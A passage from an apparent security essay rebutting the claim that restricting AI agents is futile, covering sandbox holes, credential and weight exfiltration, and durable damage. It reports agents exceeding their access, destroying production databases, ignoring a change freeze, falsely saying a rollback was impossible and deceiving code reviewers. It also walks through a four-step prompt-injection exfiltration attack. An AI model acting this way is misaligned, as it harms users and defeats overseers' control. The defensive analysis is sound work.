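Researchers and engineers have found gaps since then. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on bypasses the team had recently fixed in several features, including payment handlers and WebSockets, which keep a connection open between a page and a server. Mozilla started a similar project in April 2018 and was only beginning to roll it out to Firefox users when The Hacker News (2021) covered it. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, point out that a "site" can be so broad that a malicious page on sites.google.com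 might share a process with pay.google.com. They therefore put Firefox's libraries for decoding images, sound and video into their own small sandboxes. The faster of two methods slowed page loading by 3%.

Narayan and colleagues considered sandboxing the JavaScript engine, which runs a page's scripts, largely useless. An attacker who controls the engine can run any script, and so already controls the web application. This is the equivalence version of the futility objection, and it is correct for the web application. But the engine shares its process with other things worth protecting, and Google has built a sandbox for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

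### Nineteen holes in the V8 sandbox

V8's sandbox is a reserved region of memory that holds most of the objects a page's scripts can touch. Its designers assume an attacker can rewrite everything in the region, so objects inside it contain no direct memory addresses. They can refer only to other places in the region or to entries in a lookup table that the engine keeps outside it.

In *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) tested whether the rest of the engine treats the region as hostile. Their tool runs ordinary scripts, watches for trusted code reading values from the region, and alters some of those values just before the read, as an attacker could. If this corrupts memory outside the region, the boundary has a flaw.

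The tool found 19 security bugs. Google fixed 17, and the other two were duplicates of existing reports. In one, a sorting function read an array's length twice, so an attacker who changed the length between reads could make the function write past the end of its buffer. Another bug appeared only when the team compiled V8 without the usual optimizations. They also found that switching to a compiler six months newer changed the number of memory reads in almost 3% of the relevant lines, so a vulnerability can appear without anybody editing the code.

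This is good evidence for the second premise. The V8 sandbox protects billions of users, and it had at least 19 holes that an attacker could have found first. They weren't easy to find, though. A simpler tool that the team adapted from Google's own found one bug in ten three-day runs, while the team's tool found six. The simulated attacker also had complete control of the region from the start, which a real attacker would need another flaw to get. Code that escapes from the region is still in the rendering process, inside the browser's outer sandbox.

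### Agents that already had the keys

In penetration tests run in 2025 and published in 2026, the IBM team found more ordinary weaknesses. The GitHub assistant could run only approved shell commands. Its developers had banned the option that makes the file-search command `find` run other programs, but missed a second option that does nearly the same thing. The testers used such gaps to run their own commands and open a connection out of the container. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant.

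The second system, a platform for building chatbots, let users run Python on the company's servers. Its container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and had no limits on outgoing connections. Files persisted between sessions, so one user could find files another had left. The developers had assumed the cloud infrastructure was safe because it had hosted other applications. The monitoring didn't flag anything because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

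One team tested only two products, so the results don't show how common such setups are. In both products, the second premise was close to true because the developers had left the agent with access to so much. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that dividing even ordinary programs into compartments is still far from common practice, so agent builders probably don't do much better.

*Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, describes a related failure in seven products that run Python inside a JavaScript program. All seven tried to contain the Python code by blocking certain modules, but each left available a standard module that let the code call functions in the surrounding program, and so escape. What the code could do next depended on the host. In products built on Node.js, it could generally do whatever the host process could. Deno, another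 host, requires explicit permission for each type of action, such as reading files or starting other programs. But smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, gave Deno permission to start programs by default, so the escaped code could start them too. Hugging Face removed that component in May 2026.

The command and module lists operated on the same side of the boundary as the code they were meant to restrict. Once the code got around them, only the permissions of the surrounding process or container limited it.

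### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic put Claude Cowork's most important limits outside the virtual machine that runs its code. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and files, and it can access only two folders on the host computer's disk, one that the user selects and one for settings. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

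If the agent's code exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel and becomes root, the account with full control of a Linux system, it can switch off any protection that the guest itself enforces. According to Anthropic, four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are of this kind, and the company has deliberately kept them minimal. The other two operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would keep working. Root in the guest has no power over the host, where the keychain is stored. To reach the keychain, the code would also have to break the virtual machine software or find a program on the host that it could use to get access.

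In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command exempted. Cowork's first version had no component that could grant an exemption, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. But any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model to the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the code can reach. It also moved locally installed connectors, which link the agent to other software, to the host, where each is a potential confused deputy.

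Anthropic infers its claim about root from the design and doesn't describe a test in which a hostile model took over the guest. Its experience with actual failures is consistent with the claim. The virtual machine software and other widely used isolation tools have been dependable, while a network filter that Anthropic wrote itself let files out through an approved address.

### When the second premise is true

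The second premise is true for a particular agent and a particular harm if the agent's code can cause the harm without crossing a boundary, or if the agent can reliably break the boundary it has to cross. A confused deputy that carries out every request it receives provides no more protection than having no boundary.

The word "reliably" makes the premise hard to satisfy. Each V8 bug was a way through only until Google fixed it, so an agent would have to keep finding new ways through as engineers close the old ones, before a failed attempt gets it shut down. Models that discover new vulnerabilities make this more plausible, which is a reason to keep checking whether a given boundary still holds.

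The agent needs no such skill on the developer's laptop, because no boundary separates its code from the cloud keys. Moving the keys to a machine where that code can't run would create a boundary. To get past it, the agent would have to break into that machine or find a deputy on it.

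## Portable harm: what can be taken away and used elsewhere

Harm is portable if cutting the agent's access now would not stop it, because the agent has already taken something useful. For example, cloud keys stolen from the developer's laptop keep working after the agent's session ends.

### Four things that can leave

A signing key is a secret number that a service uses to sign tokens, which identify a user to other services. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign tokens in other people's names from any computer, so stealing the key is a portable harm. The owner can still end it by making every service reject the key.

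A company cannot fully undo the theft of its customer database. It can reset customers' passwords but cannot change their dates of birth. Each record is also useful by itself, so a thief who copies only half the database can still use those records.

Nobody can recall stolen model weights either. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect them, points out that to use the model without restrictions, a thief would then need only the computing power to run it, which is cheap compared with training, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Unlike a small piece of a database, a small piece of the weights may be worthless. RAND doubts that 1% of a model would be much use to anyone, though it warns that this could change.

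An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. An agent may write one from scratch inside its sandbox, so there may be no secret to withhold from it. Once the exploit leaves the sandbox, it remains useful until the owners of vulnerable machines install a fix, which can take years. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

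All four meet the test once a copy has left. Defenders can try to stop the copy from leaving, or can make it useless elsewhere.

### Credentials the agent can't take with it

The simplest control is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs. If the task doesn't need cloud keys, the agent won't find them in the sandbox, whatever code it runs. It can still read the project's files, use any service that doesn't require a credential, and send data wherever the network rules allow.

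People also leave keys behind by accident. RAND cites a programmer, Tom Forbes, who scanned every package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud. Sharing a project folder shares any key pasted into it. Long-running sandboxes also collect credentials from earlier jobs, so NVIDIA recommends regularly destroying and rebuilding the sandboxes.

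Some tasks do need a credential. A service that signs thousands of login tokens an hour, for example, needs a signing key. The operator can keep the key in a hardware security module, a separate device that stores the key and signs with it internally. A program sends the device data and gets back a signature, much as the unprivileged half of OpenSSH does with its monitor. An agent that runs code on the connected server can request signatures for as long as it has access, but it can't copy the key.

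However, the signatures can leave the device. If the agent gets the device to sign a ten-year login pass for the chief executive, whoever receives the pass can use it until it expires, without seeing the key. Hardware storage therefore works much better when passes expire quickly.

NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a program outside the agent's direct reach that issues short-lived tokens on demand. Such a token might expire after an hour. While the agent has access, it can keep requesting new tokens, and a broker that grants every request is another confused deputy. Once somebody cuts the agent off, a stolen token works only until it expires. This limits the harm but doesn't prevent it, because an hour is long enough to copy a database or create a hidden account.

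Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A bound token works only from one device, in one session or for one request. For example, the service may require the user's device to prove that it holds a second secret. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a similar protection in Amazon's cloud service, where the customer's software signs each request separately. Each signature authorizes only one action, so someone who copies a request can at most repeat it.

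An agent running on the device a token is bound to can use the token as freely as the developer can. If the second secret required by the binding is an ordinary file the agent can read, the agent can also defeat the binding by sending the token and the secret elsewhere. If the secret is kept in hardware, a copy of the token is useless on another device. The agent's misuse is then mostly limited to its session, apart from whatever it has already copied or changed.

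### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to break into email accounts at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board's account involves no AI agents, but it shows in detail how attackers can use a stolen key from outside the company that owns it.

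The hackers signed their own login tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens caused the email service for businesses and governments to accept it too. With both the key and the flaw, the group could get into essentially any account on that service.

By then the key should have been long out of use. Companies limit the value of a stolen key through rotation, which means regularly issuing a new key and retiring the old one. Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021 but delayed it. The company rotated its consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 it stopped altogether, after a rotation contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no automatic alert for keys that had grown too old. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had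 kept up manual rotation, finished automating it, or set up such alerts. (An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.)

Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. The group soon switched to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the key no longer worked. The hackers also kept trying to sign tokens with the revoked key. Since no legitimate system was using it any more, each attempt helped investigators trace them. But revoking the key could not retrieve the emails the group had already used it to steal.

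Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but doesn't know how the group got the key, so it is unclear whether hardware storage would have prevented the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. As of March 2024, its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure signing system through operational errors and the group had then reached it through an engineer's compromised account.

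If that is right, a hardware module would probably have stopped the theft, because the key would never have been in the memory of an ordinary program. The module would have helped less if the hackers were inside the signing system. They could then have used it to sign tokens, but only while they had access, and short-lived tokens would have expired soon after they left. The Board recommends isolated key storage in either case, though it accepts that traditional hardware modules may not handle the volume of requests at some companies.

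Some other controls would have worked even after the theft. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database and checks for the record when someone presents one, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. The Board notes that this can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens. Binding tokens to devices would have helped less, since someone who can sign any token can presumably sign one bound to their own computer. But it might have spared investigators some trouble, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices because it wrongly suspected the group was stealing tokens from them.

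### What an approved address allows

If the agent can read a long-lived key, the network is the last place to stop the agent from sending it out. This was the case in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude sent an employee's cloud keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts.

Anthropic says its model-level defenses rely on what the user wants. They can flag an instruction in a web page that conflicts with the user's request, but here the instructions were the user's request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have helped, by keeping the keys out of reach or blocking the upload.

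Sharing the prompt then created some risk. Staff posted it on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

NVIDIA considers egress control mandatory for coding agents. Blocking connections to arbitrary sites stops simple uploads and prevents an attacker from opening a remote control session on the machine. The rules must also cover name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to trusted servers and warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls.

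A leak from Claude Cowork illustrates why. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs in order to work. An outside researcher reported the following attack:

1. The attacker gets a malicious file into the user's working folder. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions, which tell it to read other files in the folder.
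3. Claude uploads those files through Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The filter sees an approved address and lets the upload through. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not prevent the upload, because the attacker had supplied a credential. The sandbox worked as designed, and Anthropic reports that the model-level defenses again had nothing unusual to detect. A log of the upload would look much like a log of normal use, because it would show a permitted program making a valid request to a permitted server.

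Anthropic now thinks of each entry on its allowlist as granting every function available at that address. It had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but the entry for its own servers, which let Claude consult the model, also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Other entries can have the same problem. A developer may approve a code-hosting site so that her agent can download a library, without considering that anyone with an account can also publish files there.

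To fix the leak, Anthropic put a second filter inside the virtual machine. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine. The filter is there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably switch off this filter along with the machine's other protections, so the fix seems stronger against an agent that has only been misled than against such code.

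### How long two terabytes takes

An egress control can also limit how much data leaves in a given time. The minimum time to remove something is its size divided by the permitted rate. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and only one gigabyte may leave each day, removing a complete copy would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The same limit would not stop a 32-byte key, which would fit in a single short message.

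The table applies the same limit to other sizes. The sizes of the database and the exploit are only illustrative.

| What leaves | Size | Minimum time at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | 2,000 gigabytes | 2,000 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 500 days |
| A quarter of the compressed weights | 125 gigabytes | 125 days |
| Records of a million customers, at five kilobytes each | 5 gigabytes | 5 days |
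| An exploit | 20 kilobytes | About two seconds |
| A signing key | 32 bytes | About three thousandths of a second |

The compressed rows matter because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight. Many models also consist partly of separate specialist components, so a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. For the two-terabyte model, that means planning for a theft that takes 200 days.

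RAND's proposals contradict the futility objection's second premise, because one of them lets researchers run arbitrary code on the weights while limiting how much data can leave the secure server where they work. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, and gives the example of a connection that carries 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take about 570 years, whatever code the researchers ran.

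The rule has to cover total output. RAND observes that even a function that reveals one weight at a time can expose the whole model if called often enough. Individual quotas also add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to copy the two-terabyte model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it in 40 months, or the compressed version in ten months.

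For protection against leading state-sponsored hackers, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that have limited bandwidth. It suggests a cap of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year across every connection, but says more research is needed to set the figure. An agent that controlled all the software on the server could change a limit set in that software, but not the bandwidth of the cable.

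Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Limiting output is difficult partly because a popular model produces a lot of legitimate output. If it sends 100 million answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, then 200 gigabytes leave daily, and a complete copy of the weights could be hidden in ten days of output. A useful limit for that model has to distinguish answers from everything else. RAND suggests separating the weights from the outside world with special-purpose hardware that can pass along requests and answers but can't run arbitrary code.

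Anthropic adopted limits of this sort in May 2025, as part of a set of protections meant to keep model weights from attackers other than governments. It described the limits as a way to turn the size of the weights to the defender's advantage, since unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress and security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This depends on detection. Stretching a theft over 125 days achieves little if nobody checks the traffic during that time.

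OpenAI has concentrated on whether a system can connect to the internet at all. In August 2026, after the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for research systems that run model-written code. OpenAI designed the network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. This helps protect small secrets as well as large ones, because a single open connection is enough to leak a key.

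### What is too small or too public to hold back

No practical volume limit can protect a 32-byte key. A program that hides data in its bills, as Lampson described, could leak the key's 256 bits in 13 bills at 20 bits each. Small secrets need the credential controls instead, because a key that the agent can't read or that has already expired doesn't need a volume limit.

Some valuable secrets are small and do not expire. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on model weights, examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Such an insight may fit into a brief conversation or be visible on a screen. It exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can lock it in one server as they can with weights. The study recommends dividing up the information so that few people and systems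 hold all of it. An agent that helps with research across a whole company conflicts with that advice, because it may see many of the pieces.

Stolen insights also weaken the protection that model weights get from their large file size. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals the methods may be able to train a comparable model without moving two terabytes of weights. Others may train an imitation on the model's answers. RAND suggests trying to detect this through unusual patterns of queries. It also concedes that limits on the volume of outgoing data may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

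The equivalence version of the futility objection is correct for information that is already public. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing copies of them, since a thief can download one. Securing a copy of a published exploit is equally pointless, but a private list of which of the company's servers are still vulnerable to that exploit is worth protecting, even though it might be only a few kilobytes long.

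## Durable harm: what remains after the agent is stopped

An agent that can't send anything out can still wreck whatever it has permission to change. The harm is durable if people would still have to find, rebuild or restore something after cutting off all the agent's access.

### Hidden accounts, altered records and lost files

Persistence means the agent has left itself a way back in, such as a hidden account or a program that runs every night, which somebody has to find. Corruption means the agent has altered code, data or agent memory that people or programs still rely on. If it changes a few suppliers' bank details in a payments database, somebody has to work out which records are wrong and rebuild them. Destruction is permanent loss. These categories can overlap, as when a line in auth.ts that accepts one secret password for every account is both corruption and persistence.

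A deletion destroys data only if no other copy exists. If an agent deletes a file that is also in last night's backup, restoring it is a nuisance, but the loss isn't permanent. The backup limits the harm even though it doesn't change what the agent can do.

Durable harm can occur without portable harm. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and the agent ran a delete command that included the user's entire home folder. Nobody received a copy of the files, and the user couldn't recover them because the drive had already erased the freed space. The reverse happened in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where Claude sent out an employee's cloud keys but destroyed nothing. In a real attack, the company would have to revoke the keys and check what the thief had done with them, but the employee's laptop would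 need no repair.

### Databases that coding agents deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by his own count, repeated the order eleven times. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. LatestLY quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described this feature and its effect on databases. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, a change that doesn't depend on the agent obeying a freeze.

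The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes a more roundabout accident from February 2026. He was letting Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. He had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. Grigorev asked Claude to remove the duplicates and copied the old file across. Claude loaded it without his noticing and ran `terraform destroy`, which removed the real system. This included two and a half years of students' coursework and the automatic snapshots, or saved copies, of the database. (Claude had earlier advised him to keep his two projects separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.)

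Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the recovery. Grigorev doesn't explain why Amazon still had a copy after receiving a request to delete everything.

The best-documented case of 2026 is the deletion of the production database at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. On Friday, April 24, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine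 seconds, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Crane thought the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, and that he was left with a copy three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers ask for them. PocketOS had its data back by Monday, according to Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their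 data* (2026), but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

The recovery came too late for Saturday morning, when the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by programs would now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did.

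Other victims recovered less. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, though the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The backup system also failed, and the producers had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

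Ordinary file-syncing services have also let people recover files that an agent deleted. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that a University of Chicago law professor got back a year of lecture notes from Dropbox. An investor whose agent deleted 15 years of family photos recovered them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

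In each case, recovery depended on a copy that the agent's command hadn't removed, and several of the victims hadn't known it existed. These cases made the news because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often deleted data is recovered.

### Controls that allow code but limit what lasts

The agent fixing auth.ts can run whatever it likes through `npm test`, and the following controls leave that ability alone.

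Discarding the environment after each session removes anything the agent installed in it. When Claude runs code for users of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, it does so in a container whose files last for one session. A hidden program placed there disappears with the container. Changes to a database, or to a folder shared with the outside, remain. (So does an investigator's problem, if the only logs were in the container.)

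Storage can also allow writes but block deletions. Claude Cowork offers this as one of three settings for a shared folder, along with read-only and full access. An agent with write access can usually still replace a file's contents with nonsense. This setting therefore works best with versioned storage, which keeps the earlier contents whenever a program changes a file. The agent can then overwrite the current version of auth.ts but not the previous one, unless it also has permission to delete versions. An offline backup is simpler, because no program can alter a disconnected disk.

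A backup is only useful if it can be restored. After his accident, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automatic process now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

Signed builds protect the programs that a company runs. A build service outside the agent's environment compiles the approved source code and signs the result with a key the agent can't use. Production servers run only programs with a valid signature. If an agent gets onto a server and replaces the login program with its own version, the server won't run it unless the agent can also change the software that checks signatures. Verified startup protects that software. When the machine starts, the hardware uses a built-in key to check the first program, that program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If the agent has altered any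 of them, the check fails.

Neither control helps if the secret password was already in auth.ts when the build service compiled it. The signature proves where a program came from but doesn't prove that it's harmless. Somebody has to read the change before it goes into production, which is easier if the agent works on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code that people merge later. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after a 13-hour outage in December 2025. According to press reports that Docker summarizes, Amazon's agent Kiro had deleted a production environment to rebuild it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the AI's involvement a coincidence, but peer review would have been useful in either case.

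Reviewers can be fooled. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code (TechTarget, *When AI agents go rogue*, 2026). Review therefore works better against mistakes than against an agent trying to deceive the reviewer.

Revoking access ends the agent's persistence only if every route back in is closed. Ending the session and canceling the agent's token don't disable a second account that the agent created for itself. The people cleaning up need to use logs the agent couldn't edit to list every account, key and permission created with its credential. They also need to rotate any key the agent could have read.

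### Memory that survives the reset

Discarding the environment doesn't remove anything that the next session loads from elsewhere, such as a poisoned CLAUDE.md file. Agents increasingly keep other material that carries the same risk, including notes about their users and records of unfinished work. Anthropic compares instructions planted in such material to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer.

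*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes several attacks of this type. In one of them, MINJA (2025), the attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory and only sends the agent queries, as any user could. MINJA had a 98.2% success rate at planting entries in memory, but that figure doesn't measure how often the entries later made the agent do harm. Other researchers found that planted entries could redirect what an agent does on later tasks.

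Chu counted three papers on memory attacks and defenses across sessions in the first round of the survey, which ended in April 2025, and six a year later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, which makes defenses hard to compare. Chu sorted the papers alone and doesn't claim the counts are exact, but the absence of a benchmark doesn't depend on exact counts.

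Some of the remedies for altered files should also work for an agent's memory. If the system keeps old versions of the memory and records where each entry came from, people can restore a version from before the attack. They need to know when the attack happened, which may be hard to establish because a planted entry may do nothing for weeks. Anthropic expects that classifiers will need to check what an agent loads at startup, though they will presumably miss some planted entries, as its other classifiers miss some attacks. Docker recommends turning off persistent memory for agents that handle sensitive operations. This is crude, but it removes one place where an attacker could leave an instruction.

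### Adding up the harm

A simple model shows how these controls reduce harm without restricting code. Let *r* be the average rate of harm while the agent has access, *T* the length of time that access lasts, and *C* the cost of what remains afterwards. Then

total harm = *r* × *T* + *C*

The first term is session-bound harm. *C* covers the work of finding, rebuilding and restoring what the agent damaged, the value of anything that can't be restored, and any further damage from things the agent sent out. Persistence mostly increases *T*, because the agent still has access as long as a hidden account works, even if everyone believes that access has ended. Detection matters for the same reason. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems in three incidents, one of which had gone undetected for months.

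Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts reads a poisoned README. In its first hour it deletes an archive of old contracts that people seldom open, then starts mining cryptocurrency on the rented machines in its environment, which costs the company $500 an hour. Nobody notices for ten days. The mining costs $500 × 240 hours, or $120,000. Reconstructing the archive from paper and email costs another $400,000. (All these figures are invented.)

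If the company discards the environment every eight hours and starts again from a clean copy, the mining costs at most $4,000. If it has a usable backup, restoring the archive costs $20,000. The totals are:

| | No usable backup | Backup kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Environment runs until somebody notices | $520,000 | $140,000 |
| Environment discarded every eight hours | $404,000 | $24,000 |

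The agent has the same shell and permissions in its environment in all four cases. Using both controls cuts the total by about 95%, which contradicts the claim that further restrictions are futile.

The result depends on the assumptions. If each new session reads the same README and starts mining again, the resets save very little. A 48-hour grace period like Railway's would have expired long before anyone noticed the contracts were gone, though it would have been long enough for PocketOS, where the loss was obvious at once. If the agent also leaked the contracts and the leak cost $1 million, each of the four totals would rise by $1 million. The two controls would then cut the total by only about a third, because neither affects a copy that has already leaked.

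### Whether the agent can reach the backups

A capable agent that wants to cause lasting damage will presumably go after the backups too, as human attackers already do. Microsoft (2025) describes how a ransomware group it calls Storm-0501 took over an account with the highest privileges in a large company's cloud. The group created a back door that let it sign in as almost any user. It then copied the company's data to its own servers and began deleting the originals, along with snapshots and backups, so the company couldn't restore them without paying.

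Some deletions failed because the company had locked some resources and protected some storage with immutability policies, which prevent anyone from overwriting or deleting the data. The group removed several of the locks and policies and kept deleting. Where it could not remove a policy, it encrypted the data with a new key and then deleted the key. But Microsoft's cloud keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so an owner can retrieve the key and read the data again.

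The intruders had the same administrator account throughout this stage and were clearly willing to attack the backups. The company lost the data behind a lock that this account could remove, but it could still recover the data behind a policy that the account couldn't remove. The attack shows that some protections can withstand an attacker who controls almost everything else. It is a single case, described by the company that sells the cloud service, so it doesn't show how much intact backups save on average.

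If an agent can delete both the database and its backups with one token, protecting the database alone achieves little, and the equivalence version of the futility objection is correct about that arrangement. Crane believed he was in this position. Grigorev's new protection against deletion is somewhat better, but he notes that anyone with the right permissions can switch it off from the command line. It would probably prevent another accident, since the agent would have to disable it on purpose, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had set out to delete the database.

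Against such an agent, the backups need to be somewhere its authority doesn't reach. For example, a backup service can read the database with its own credential and store the copies in a separate account for which the agent has no credential. Running more code in the production environment doesn't give the agent permission to delete those copies. It would have to break into the backup account, find a credential that somebody left within its reach, or get a confused deputy, such as an administration tool that manages both accounts, to delete them. The PocketOS agent did find a credential left within its reach, so this isn't a remote possibility.

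An agent that can't touch the backups can still corrupt the data that goes into them. If it alters a few records a day, each night's backup will include the errors, and after a month a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have no clean copy left. Longer retention helps, as does checking the contents of a restored database against an independent record. Grigorev's nightly test counts the rows in a table, which would reveal an empty database but not a changed bank account number.

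## How much another layer is worth

Backups that the agent can't reach cost money, and so does every other control described so far. The futility objection's fourth premise, that restrictions have costs, is therefore true. If its third premise were also true, a restriction the agent can get around would prevent no harm, and any cost would be too much.

### Benefit minus cost

A layer is worth having when the expected harm it removes, given the other layers, exceeds its cost. As a formula:

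value = *n* × *s* × *h* − *k*

Here *n* is the number of harmful incidents a company expects each year with its existing layers, and *s* is the share of those incidents that the new layer would stop. For a layer that only limits harm, such as a backup, *s* is the share of the harm it would remove. The average harm from one incident is *h*, which the company can calculate with the earlier formula *r* × *T* + *C*. The layer's yearly cost is *k*, which includes delays, mistakes and any damage the layer does to other layers.

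The existing layers affect both *n* and *s*. Incidents they already stop don't count toward *n*. The ones that get past them may be unusually hard to stop, so a filter that catches 90% of attacks when tested alone may catch a much smaller share of these.

The third premise wrongly sets *s* to zero whenever the agent can get around the layer, even if it doesn't always do so. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year costing $10,000 each, and the agent gets around a new layer in seven of them. The layer saves $30,000 a year, so it's worth buying if it costs less than that.

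### A hundred attempts

A defender of the third premise can reply that an agent may try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. A filter that blocks 99.9% of attempts can therefore be a poor defense against an agent that keeps trying, since the chance of at least one success is 9.5% over 100 tries and 63% over 1,000.

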